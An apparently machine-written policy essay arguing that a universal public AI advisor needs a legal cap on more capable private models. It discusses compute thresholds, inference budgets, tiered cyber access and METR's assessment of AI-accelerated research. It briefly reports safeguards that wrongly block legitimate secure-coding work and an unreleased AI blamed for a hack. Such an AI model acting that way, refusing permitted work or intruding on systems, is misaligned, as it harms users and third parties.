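# A Universal Public AI Advisor with a Legal Cap on More Capable Private AI

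## A public AI advisor as a floor and a legal cap as a ceiling

A universal public AI advisor is a proposed AI system that would answer questions and give advice to everyone on equal terms. Its supporters want to prevent any company or state from gaining power over others by having better advice. A legal cap would go further by barring private developers from building or using AI more capable than the public system. The public system would then set both the minimum capability available to everyone and the legal maximum.

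### From good answers to power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the book *Superintelligence*, used the word "oracle" for an AI that does nothing but answer questions. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, sets the oracle beside the "genie", which carries out a command and then waits for the next, and the "sovereign", which acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. An oracle sounds mild by comparison. Bostrom argued, though, that each type could more or less do the work of the others: someone who cannot order the machine to build a thing can ask it for the blueprint. Bostrom also pointed out that people might misuse an oracle that works exactly as intended, and this is the worry behind a public advisor. (Wide access does nothing for a separate worry, that the oracle itself may be unsafe. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected long ago that a system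 needs goals even to decide how to think about a question.)

Good answers give people power mostly where they compete. A trading firm that foresees a shortage a day before its rivals can buy from them at the old price. In a lawsuit, the better-advised side finds the clause or precedent that the other side missed. A political campaign wants to know which words will win over which voters, and AI already does well at a related task. GeekWire's *Does AI bolster or undercut democracy?* describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 5,734 Britons discussed questions such as Brexit and immigration. They preferred an AI mediator's group statements to a human mediator's, and the groups ended up less divided. Brenner (2026) writes in *Myth of the AI Oracle* that AI has already transformed battlefield tactics and targeting.

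An AI company could also gather economic power very fast if its own models sped up the building of better models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that this might be virtually impossible for outsiders to detect and might face no constraints.

Brenner, who once headed US counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI can serve as an oracle. In 1962 the United States flew no U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days, and CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviets had placed no offensive missiles there, because the Soviets had never done such a thing before. A system that learns only from past data would tend to make the same mistake. Brenner adds that the future is contingent, that rivals react to each other's moves, and that leaders with closed minds ignore good warnings anyway. This seems right as an argument against a machine that foresees wars and revolutions, but the case for a public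 advisor requires only that the better-advised side wins more often. Brenner grants that AI can lengthen warning times by hours or days, which is a lot in a market or a battle. The limits he describes probably matter least in law, where most of the material is already in writing.

### The counterweight argument

The case for universal access as a counterweight to private power runs roughly as follows.

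1. A capable enough advisor helps whoever uses it to win contests over money, votes, lawsuits and territory.
2. In a contest, what counts is how much better one side's advice is than the other's.
3. A public advisor gives everyone the same model on equal terms.
4. Nobody privately holds a better model. *(This premise fails if a developer keeps a stronger model for itself.)*
5. People are able to act on the advice they get.

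If all five premises hold, no company or state gains power over the others by having better advice. The legal cap is meant to make premise 4 true. Improving the public model will not make it true, because a developer that stays ahead keeps its advantage however good the public model becomes.

Premise 4 is false today. In August, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic had an unreleased model that its staff used "heavily" for coding, agentic work (tasks the AI carries out by itself over many steps) and data generation. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe for AI R&D* (Brinton, 2026) put the average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models from February to September at about 5 points on a capability index.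 The gap may well last, since it exists partly for safety reasons. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources who see AI's power growing faster than humans' ability to control it.

Premises 2 and 5 limit what a cap could achieve even if it worked perfectly. Much advice has nothing to do with contests. A person who wants to understand a diagnosis or fill in a tax form benefits from a good public advisor whatever anyone else has, so the case for a cap has to rest on competitive uses alone. Even in a contest, a tenant who knows exactly which motion to file may still be unable to pay the court fee. GeekWire's article describes a wider debate on AI and democracy in which pessimists focus on who controls AI and optimists on who gets to use it. It compares AI to a hydroelectric dam, where a few owners hold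 the turbines but anyone can plug into the grid. Universal access would give everyone use of AI without settling who controls it, which is the concern of premise 4.

The *floor* is the level of AI capability that everyone is guaranteed. The *ceiling*, or cap, is the level above which the law forbids development or use. The *public-private gap* is the difference in capability between the best model the public can use and the best model any private developer uses internally. Only an *exempt developer*, such as an international consortium, may build models above the ceiling.

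As a simplification, suppose a single number measures capability. Let $F$ be the floor, $C$ the ceiling and $P$ the best private model, and suppose the public has nothing better than the floor. The gap is then $P - F$. If everyone obeys the ceiling, $P$ is at most $C$, so the gap is at most $C - F$. The law therefore permits a large gap if the ceiling is far above the floor, and rules out any gap only if $C = F$.

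If the floor and the ceiling are equal, a government can allow private developers only what it is willing to give to everybody, including criminals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that neither concentrated nor wider access is automatically safe, because concentrated access could give a few organizations disproportionate authority, while wider access raises the question of whether anyone can monitor powerful capabilities. One solution is to exempt a developer from the cap so that it can study dangerous models that nobody else may have. But the public-private gap as defined here excludes that developer's lead over the public, and whoever controls the developer may hold the advantage that the cap was supposed to abolish.

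### Training, inference and weights

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called *weights*, that determine how it turns a question into an answer. Training is the long process of adjusting those numbers until the answers are good. Inference is running the finished model. The distinction matters for a cap because anyone who has a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model without repeating the training.

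Both activities use *compute*, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defines as the processing power required to train or run AI models. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into making a model, and inference compute is the computing power that runs it afterwards. A rough figure for training compute comes from multiplying the number of chips, the operations each chip can perform per second, the share of that speed it reaches in practice (its utilisation) and the time in seconds. With purely illustrative numbers, 10,000 chips that each manage $10^{15}$ operations per second at 40% utilisation for 100 days give

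$$10^{4} \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (8.64 \times 10^{6}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Most proposals for a ceiling set it in these units. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, favour compute because chips are physical objects that regulators can find, and because the amount of compute tracks, imperfectly, how capable the resulting model is. They suggested a limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which the imaginary cluster would pass in three days. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a limit of $10^{27}$, which the cluster would take about eight years to reach. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that better algorithms will weaken the link between compute and capability, so they would lower the limit over time.

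When training ends, the same chips can run inference. If a long, carefully reasoned answer takes $10^{16}$ operations (again an illustrative figure), the cluster can produce 400 such answers a second, or about 35 million a day. A company that keeps the model private can use all of this capacity itself.

### What a ceiling can forbid

A law could forbid developers to train a stronger model, to use one internally or to sell one.

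A ban on sale alone would backfire by widening the public-private gap, because the developer could keep using its best model while its customers lost access to it. The ban would not affect Anthropic's Model 2, which the company has no plans to release.

A ban on internal use directly addresses premise 4, but it leaves the weights on the company's disks, and the company could break the ban just by loading them onto chips. Inspectors would therefore have to see what the company does inside its own data centres. Such a ban can also be limited to AI development. Brinton would let labs use only publicly released models for their internal research and development. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would bar a developer from using a model to build its successor until the public has had access to the model for at least 90 days. As worded, neither rule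 would stop executives from asking an unreleased model how to beat a competitor or win over a legislature, and those are the uses that the counterweight argument is about.

Banning the training run prevents the weights from ever existing. Large runs are also comparatively easy to notice because they need many chips for a long time. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime of this type, in which states prohibit training above a compute threshold, move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would undermine the threshold, and check on one another. A training ban alone does not restrict strong models that already exist. If someone had already created catastrophically dangerous systems, the paper says, states would have to monitor inference too, either by detecting prohibited workloads or by verifying that chips run only approved models. A cap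 that starts now, with stronger models already in private hands, would therefore have to cover internal use as well as training.

### Four combinations

Without a floor or a ceiling, a developer chooses which models to rent out and keeps the rest to itself. This is broadly the situation today. An engineer at Anthropic works with Model 2, customers get the models on the price list, and people who cannot pay get whatever free version the company decides to offer.

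A floor without a ceiling would give everyone a free advisor, for example on a terminal in every public library, and still let an investment firm pay for a better one. *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI* (2024), an essay on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, proposes this kind of floor. It compares a public AI option to public roads and the federal postal system, and says it should guarantee universal access and set a standard "that private services must surpass to compete". Private services are meant to be better under this proposal, so the essay doesn't support a cap.

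A ceiling without a floor restricts training runs but doesn't determine who may use the permitted models or at what price. Inspectors could halt every training run above the threshold while the company with the best lawful model rents it only to three banks. *The Closing Window* and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* take this approach because their purpose is to prevent dangerous AI.

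If the public advisor and the legal cap are set at the same level of capability, a tenant fighting an eviction, the landlord's lawyers and the finance ministry all use the same model, because no better one is legal. The lawyers may still be able to ask it a thousand times as many questions, because a cap on a model's capability does not limit how much inference compute its users can buy. Premise 3 therefore needs rules on quantity as well.

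Most published proposals include only a floor or only a ceiling, or connect the two loosely. Hausenloy and colleagues would give one consortium a monopoly on advanced AI and distribute the benefits among member states, probably starting with scientific breakthroughs. Forethought's plan bans frontier training outside an international project and offers cheap but restricted access to countries in good standing, so its floor applies to governments, and they can lose it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) combines compute-based regulation with a US-led allied project and aims for "benefits widely shared", which falls short of an advisor open to everyone. The rules proposed by Patel and Brinton come closest to tying the ceiling to the floor, because what a lab may use for research would depend on what the public already has. But both rules would let the permitted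 level rise with every release, and neither would oblige a lab to offer the released model at a price everyone can afford.

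## What the public advisor has to supply

A government that promises everyone the same advisor has to decide who builds it, who pays, how much each person may use it, what it refuses to do, and whether people reach it over the internet or download its weights. Premise 3 of the counterweight argument, that everyone has the same model on equal terms, can fail at any of these points.

### Builder, payer and delivery

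The government could train a model itself, hire a company to supply one, or use one from an exempt developer, though the developer might offer only limited access. Hiring a company is the quickest way to get a strong model. But if the company keeps a better model for its own staff, premise 4 no longer holds.

A state-built advisor has a different problem, because people often need advice against the state. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes giving anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulatory case, access to AI at least as capable as whatever the government may use in that action. A government could meet this floor by giving the person a better model or by limiting its own officials to a weaker one, which would amount to a narrow cap on the government's own AI use. The proposal does not cover disputes between private parties.

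A $20 monthly plan for each of about 340 million Americans would cost about $82 billion a year at the retail price, and a $200 plan would cost about $816 billion. However, Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the price of a given level of AI performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, on benchmarks in maths, science and games of skill. If the cost of a fixed standard of advice fell at that rate, the larger plan would cost about $63 billion after one year and $5 billion after two. The savings would be much smaller if the floor had to keep up with the newest models. A fixed cap would therefore make the floor cheaper to provide, as long as work on lowering the cost of running models continued.

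Remote service on this scale is already routine. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that the company has more than a billion active users. A remote operator can enforce refusals and ration computing time, but it can also read people's questions and cut off their access.

Nobody can withdraw published weights once people have copies, and a user with enough hardware can ask questions in private. Refusals are much weaker in published models because users can retrain the model to drop them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model with published weights, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

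Weights are also of little use without chips to run them. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects open weights to matter somewhat less if models come to need much more computing power after release. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Most other countries that downloaded a public model would probably have to rent foreign machines to run it for everyone.

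### Longer runs and more copies

Two people with the same model can get very different results if one runs it for longer, because a model usually does better when it can try more approaches, check its work and start again. Providers measure usage in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models increasingly large token budgets and recorded how often they succeeded. Raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. In a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some took up to 50 million. A user with a small allowance would have seen the model fail at those tasks and probably concluded that it couldn't do them.

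Fifty million tokens are expensive for one answer. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, so the run would cost $400 to $2,000 before discounts.

In its cybersecurity tests, AISI also found that each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate, although the samples were too small to fix the rates precisely. Suppose a member of the public has a budget $b_1$ and a rival with the same model has $b_2$. If one doubling adds $\beta$ to the success rate, the rival's lead is roughly

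$$\beta \log_2\left(\frac{b_2}{b_1}\right).$$

The rival's lead here depends only on the ratio of its budget to the public one. A rival with 16 times the public budget is four doublings ahead. If the government doubles the public allowance and the rival also doubles its spending, the lead stays the same.

This pattern must end eventually, because no success rate can exceed 100%. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, finds diminishing returns across several benchmarks, and concludes in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute still limits what a model can do in total. That limit may be far above what models achieve in ordinary use, however. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) covers six leading models on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics and medicine, and finds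 that scores at a fixed budget don't fully show what the models can do. Tillman (2026) points out in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* that some models now keep improving at budgets well beyond the largest they used on any task in training.

Money can also buy more copies of an AI. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) distinguishes extra compute on a single task, where measured gains in quality level off, from extra compute spread over more tasks. More copies help only in some contests. A political campaign that tests 500 messages a night has an advantage over a rival that can afford to test only five, but a landlord who runs 500 copies on 500 eviction cases has no advantage over any one tenant who also has a copy.

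Customers can also pay for more speed. Anthropic's fast mode generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price, which is poor value for someone filling in a tax form but may be excellent value for a trading firm.

### A researcher's day and a subscriber's month

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that the company's median researcher uses $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, the per-token rates that outside developers pay. Over a month of 21 working days, that comes to $50,400, which is 2,520 times the price of a $20 monthly plan and 252 times that of a $200 one.

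Those ratios exaggerate the difference in computing power, because a plan charges a flat fee for use up to a limit, and that use can be worth far more than the fee. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a subscriber who reaches the limit of a $200 plan gets about $2,500 of use a month at list prices. The median researcher therefore uses about as much in a day as that subscriber can use in a month.

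| User | Monthly fee | Monthly use at list prices | Researcher's use as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 plan, used to the limit | $20 | about $250, if the limit is as generous as the $200 plan's | about 200 |
| $200 plan, used to the limit | $200 | about $2,500 | about 20 |
| Median OpenAI researcher | none | about $50,400 | 1 |

The comparison is still rough. Mink, of the newsletter The Rundown AI, notes that OpenAI values its researchers' use at published rates, not at what the company pays internally. The plan figures are maximums that few subscribers reach, while the researcher's figure is actual use. Lab staff may also use models that have no list price. Parekh describes an unreleased Anthropic model that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. Those tokens would cost roughly $1,250 at today's top list price, or $3,900 at the price of an earlier restricted model.

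Even so, a 20-fold difference is a little over four doublings, which is more than the tenfold step that AISI tested, and it is growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series published in September, gives the median researcher's use as just over $600 a day in mid-August. The fourfold rise since then fits the pace that Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. A government allowance that matched the median researcher's use in August would have covered only a quarter of the November figure.

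In August, OpenAI's research staff ran AI agents for about 25 hours (3.1 eight-hour workdays) per human workday. No government could match that for everyone today. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports an upper estimate that the world could soon run nearly 2 billion agents if all of them use cheap models. If those agents ran day and night and were shared equally among some 8.2 billion people, each person would get about six hours a day of a weaker model. The limit is rising quickly, since the capacity to run agents more than quadrupled in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*.

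Most people would not use 25 hours a day. At OpenAI, the 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000 a day in August, over ten times the median, so equal access to a tool leads to very unequal use. Giving everyone the same monthly quota would probably waste a lot of capacity, because a person may need little advice for years and then a great deal during a lawsuit. A small personal allowance would cover ordinary questions, and in formal disputes the public service could match the other side's budget. This would extend Amodei's principle from model quality to the amount of use.

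It is hard to match the other side's spending when nobody knows how much it spends. Buyers outside the labs can already spend far more than any subscription plan costs. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* puts the cost of software developer Peter Steinberger's 100 agents at about $13,000 per agent per month, or $3,000 after optimisation.

### Refusals and the case of Claude Mythos

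Since anyone can use a public advisor, including people planning attacks, it has to refuse some requests for biological or cyber help. If vetted users can get that help, the system has two levels of access by design. Anthropic used several versions of this arrangement for its Claude Mythos models in 2026.

Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to about 200 organisations, including the US government, after the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. In June it released a public version with safeguards, Claude Fable 5, which South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) described as the company's most powerful model for wider use. Days later, on June 12, the Trump administration ordered a halt on national-security grounds, and Anthropic suspended public access, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for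 over 100 organizations* (2026).

The order concerned access by foreign nationals, and its effects depended more on nationality than on need. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* that the American firms Cisco and Dragos kept the preview while ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lost access. Constantin (2026) reported in *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* that, two weeks after the order, the government cleared the stronger Mythos 5 for more than 100 trusted American organisations. The same article reported that the public model stayed restricted, which left the public without access to either model for a time.

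Public access later returned, and the two levels became a regular product. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) set up three tiers for approved security professionals, while the models open to everyone still blocked most cyber work. Since November, Fable 5.2 has been available to all users and Mythos 5.2 by application. Anthropic says they are the same underlying model and Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards.

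This complicates a legal cap, because the floor and the ceiling can have the same training compute, and even the same weights, while one group can do things with the model that the other can't. The gap $P - F$ may be zero for legal advice and large for cybersecurity, and a single number for capability would hide that difference.

How much the advisor's refusals matter depends on the contest. A tenant or a small investor loses little when the advisor refuses to write an attack on a power grid. For states, cyber capability is a source of power, and the US government was among the first users of Mythos Preview. Ordinary software firms are in between. Anthropic acknowledges that it is still working to reduce false positives, cases where the safeguards block legitimate secure coding. A small firm may therefore be refused help with fixing its own product when an approved competitor would not be.

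People without access to the strongest models can still get some of the benefit. Anthropic (2026) launched free security scans of open-source software (code that anyone may use and modify) using its strongest models. This works for defence because one repair protects everyone who runs the repaired code, but it would not work for advice on how to beat a competitor.

### Public models and national schemes

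The nearest thing to a public advisor that a state has paid for is probably Apertus. Two Swiss federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They published the weights, the training data and the methods, and a non-profit project, the Public AI Inference Utility, lets people use the model online. The larger version has 70 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) and learned from 15 trillion tokens. A standard approximation allows six operations per parameter per token, so its training compute was about

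$$6 \times (7 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.5 \times 10^{13}) \approx 6.3 \times 10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

The research group Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, three times as much as this version of Apertus. Better data and methods make up some of the difference, but Apertus is still far below Fable 5.2 and other leading models. Its training compute nevertheless exceeds the limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested, so their cap would have forbidden the Swiss institutes to train it.

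Spain has funded a smaller family of models, ALIA, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. These projects are valuable for local languages and for research that needs open training data, but they are a weak counterweight to a company with a frontier model. A government that mainly wanted a stronger free advisor could do better by running a commercial model with published weights, such as GLM 5.3, on public machines, though it would depend on the company to publish the next one.

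National access schemes mostly rent a company's model or supply computing time. Estonia's AI Leap programme began in September 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students and an education version of ChatGPT. The US National AI Research Resource pilot gives computing time, data and models to researchers and teachers. Both schemes serve selected groups.

The Guardian reported in August 2025 that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, had discussed providing ChatGPT Plus to every UK resident at a cost of up to £2 billion, though Kyle apparently never took the idea very seriously. That is about £29 per person a year for a plan that normally cost about £240. A universal plan could therefore cost far less than the retail figures above, presumably because many people would hardly use it.

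### When an advisor counts as a floor

An advisor provides a floor in the sense that the counterweight argument needs only if it meets conditions like these:

1. Anyone can use it without a fee, an application or a nationality test. Estonia's scheme fails this for everyone outside its schools.
2. Each person has a guaranteed amount of computing time, at a guaranteed speed, even when demand is high. The guarantee has to rise as private use rises, because the lead depends on the ratio between them.
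3. The government states the floor as tested performance at that allowance. A promise of "the same model" is compatible with a 20-fold difference in use.
4. Refusals apply equally to companies, officials and the public. Where vetted users get an exception, a public body decides who qualifies, publishes the list and hears appeals, and the users may not turn the extra capability against competitors.
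5. The operator cannot cut off a person or a group without due process. Fable 5 could not have met this condition in June 2026.
6. Neither the operator nor the government can read a user's questions. Without this, a person in a dispute with the state would be showing the case to the other side.

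## Whether a public floor holds without a cap

Even if a government met all of these conditions and gave everyone the best model on the market, a developer could still concentrate power by keeping a better model for itself and using it to gain a lasting advantage. Until recently, outsiders could only guess how far ahead the private models were. Then METR, an outside group that evaluates AI models, reported on figures from inside Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

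### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the METR staff did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, so they probably had to rely largely on figures the company produced.

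Anthropic scores its models on the AECI, its own version of a public index that combines many tests into one number. METR estimated that the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

A confidence interval covers only the noise in one way of analysing the scores. When METR tried other ways, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and when it added other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

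This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart with both a jump and a steeper slope afterwards, and got ratios of 1.63 to 1.69. An acceleration therefore seems likely, but its size is unsettled.

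Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR also has some reason not to complain, since it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

People who had only Anthropic's public statements knew even less. In August the company told the public that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, the company called it plausible that the speed-up exceeded two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already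 have crossed the company's early warning threshold. People who depend on a public floor would want to know how far behind they are, and at present they learn this mostly from the developer.

### Five points on the index

Model 4, the newest internal Anthropic model in METR's appendix, scored 178.6 on the AECI. The Chinese outlet 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026) compares this with 174.5 for Opus 5.5 and 172.5 for Mythos 5.1, so Model 4 is about 4 points ahead of Opus 5.5.

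In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used METR's chart to calculate the gap for each day from late February, when most Anthropic staff got an early version of Mythos Preview, to late September, when they got Model 4. The gap averaged about 5 points, or 5.4 after accounting for the period when Anthropic had withdrawn Fable.

A point on this index has no natural meaning of the kind that a degree or a dollar has. As *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains, the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that can compare test-takers who answered different questions. It places every model's ability $\theta$ and every benchmark's difficulty $d$ on the same scale. In the standard form of the method, the expected score is

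$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - d)}},$$

where $a$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Take $a = 0.1$ as an illustration. On a benchmark where the public model scores 50%, a private model with a five-point lead would score about 62%. On an easier one where the public model already scores 95%, the private model would score about 97%. The same lead is worth a lot on tasks at the edge of what the public model can do and very little on tasks it has nearly mastered.

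dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so Brinton's five points are about nine weeks of progress. At the pace before October 2025, roughly 15 points a year, they would have taken four months.

Neither conversion should be relied on too heavily. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI progress, compares the index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. Anthropic's version also uses hundreds of benchmarks that are mostly internal and only sparsely linked to the public ones, so its points are not comparable with points on the public index.

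The index may also understate the strongest models, because they score close to the maximum on more and more of its tests. This could help explain why Mills's sources call the unreleased models "far more powerful" than the released ones, when the difference on the index is about nine weeks. Another possible explanation is that the sources, who spoke in late November, had seen newer models.

The lead also varied a lot around the average. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date. dprkay equates this gap to three weeks of progress and takes it as a sign that each pair came from the same training run. At other times the lead must have been well above 5 points. An organisation that wanted to exploit its lead could wait until it was that large, so the peak gap probably matters more than the average.

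### What happens when progress speeds up

The release lag is the time between a developer's staff getting a model and the public getting one as good. If progress is steady, the public-private gap is simply

$$\text{gap} = \text{release lag} \times \text{rate of progress}.$$

If the lag is three months and models improve by 15 points a year, roughly Anthropic's earlier pace, the public is 3.75 points behind. If the rate doubles and release habits stay the same, the gap doubles to 7.5 points.

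| Release lag | Rate of progress | Public-private gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 15 points a year | 3.75 points |
| 3 months | 30 points a year | 7.5 points |
| 6 months | 30 points a year | 15 points |
| 12 months | 30 points a year | 30 points |

At the faster rate, the developer would have to release its models within about six and a half weeks to bring the gap back to 3.75 points. METR's estimate of the speed-up is uncertain, so the size of the gap is too. With the lag still at three months, a 1.4-fold speed-up would leave the public about 5 points behind, and a 2.8-fold speed-up would leave it more than 10 points behind.

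A universal floor by itself does not change the lag or the rate. The government can promise everyone the best released model, but the developer still chooses when to release it. A badly run floor could leave the people who rely on it further behind. If a public agency takes six months to buy, test and install each new model, its users are six months further behind than paying customers, which adds 15 points to their gap at a rate of 30 points a year.

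Whether the gap matters more in points or in weeks depends on the use. In a single contest, the difference in ability matters, so a fixed lag does more harm when progress is faster. For a hospital waiting for a tool to find holes in its software, what matters more is the number of weeks, which does not grow just because progress is faster.

### Reasons the lag may lengthen

Patel expects both factors to grow. To release a model, the developer has to build filters against misuse, arrange secure hosting with its cloud partners, deal with lawyers and the press, and train the model in skills its own researchers do not need, such as designing slides. This work takes time away from building the next model. Releases might also become unpopular once each one clearly threatens the jobs of another group of workers, and a company could avoid the anger by keeping its best models for internal use.

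Patel argues that the benefit of release falls while these drawbacks grow, because a developer stands to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of today's AI. *Dwarkesh on public model release* (AdamYedidia, 2026) quotes his supporting figures, which come from a leaked letter by the investment fund Situational Awareness. According to the letter, Anthropic's own staff and systems account for about a third of all use of Claude, up from less than 10% in the first half of the year, and more than 70% of the company's computing power goes to training, experiments or its own use of Claude.

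These are an investor's estimates of where the computing power goes. They fit Patel's account, but a company could use a third of Claude's computing power internally and still release every model promptly.

Caution could lengthen the lag even if nobody is seeking an advantage. Mills reports a debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI over whether to stop releasing frontier models to the public and keep them for internal use. Some people see a solution in keeping the strongest AI inside the companies and giving outsiders products built on it. OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. That is true, but a company that believes it may delay both release and internal use, or only release.

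So far, though, the lags have been short, averaging nine weeks compared with the three months in the example above. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, only weeks after Opus 5.5. Developers also have a strong commercial reason to keep releasing good models. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, written in spring 2026, put OpenAI's revenue growth at three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's at tenfold, and noted that revenue pays for more computing power. A developer that stopped selling good models would have to get that money from investors.

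Commercial pressure, however, only requires a company to sell something better than its rivals do, which need not be its best model. If two developers are level, neither can hold back for long. But a developer six months ahead of everyone else could sell a five-month-old model and still have the best product on the market. Patel's argument is therefore most convincing for a company with a long lead, which is also the case where holding back would concentrate the most power.

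The lag seems more likely to lengthen than shorten over the next few years, mainly because stronger models will need more safety work before release. No lengthening appears yet in the figures from Anthropic, which cover one company for about seven months.

### Contests that a small lead can decide

In cyber conflict, an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If a private model can find flaws that the best public model cannot, people outside the company cannot find and repair them until a comparable model comes out, and an attacker with the private model can exploit them until then. Models at this level can get into real systems. Mills attributes the hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others, to unreleased AI. Mills counts the hack among the industry's safety failures, not as a deliberate use of private AI, but a government with the same model could do it on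 purpose.

Trading also rewards small leads, because the price moves as soon as the first firm acts. But a lead on the AECI may not carry over to trading, because METR's figures cover tasks with definite answers, while next week's copper price depends on what millions of other people do.

The contest to build the next model is the most important of these, because winning it could lead to winning the others. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, as saying that GPT-6 Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, and that it raised productivity so much that some plans moved up by six months. Just after Astra came out, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, from a significantly more capable model. Rivals were only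 starting to get access to Astra when OpenAI already had that better model.

The question for liberty is whether such a private lead compounds faster than it spreads. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) provides most of the material for a rough answer. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment.) Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. If compute grows at its old rate and overall progress has doubled, algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Research also requires computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, research speed rises only with the square root of labour, so a speed-up of two to three times requires four to nine times as much labour. Later discoveries are harder to make than early ones, which raises the figure to perhaps ten times. Anthropic's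 staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models.

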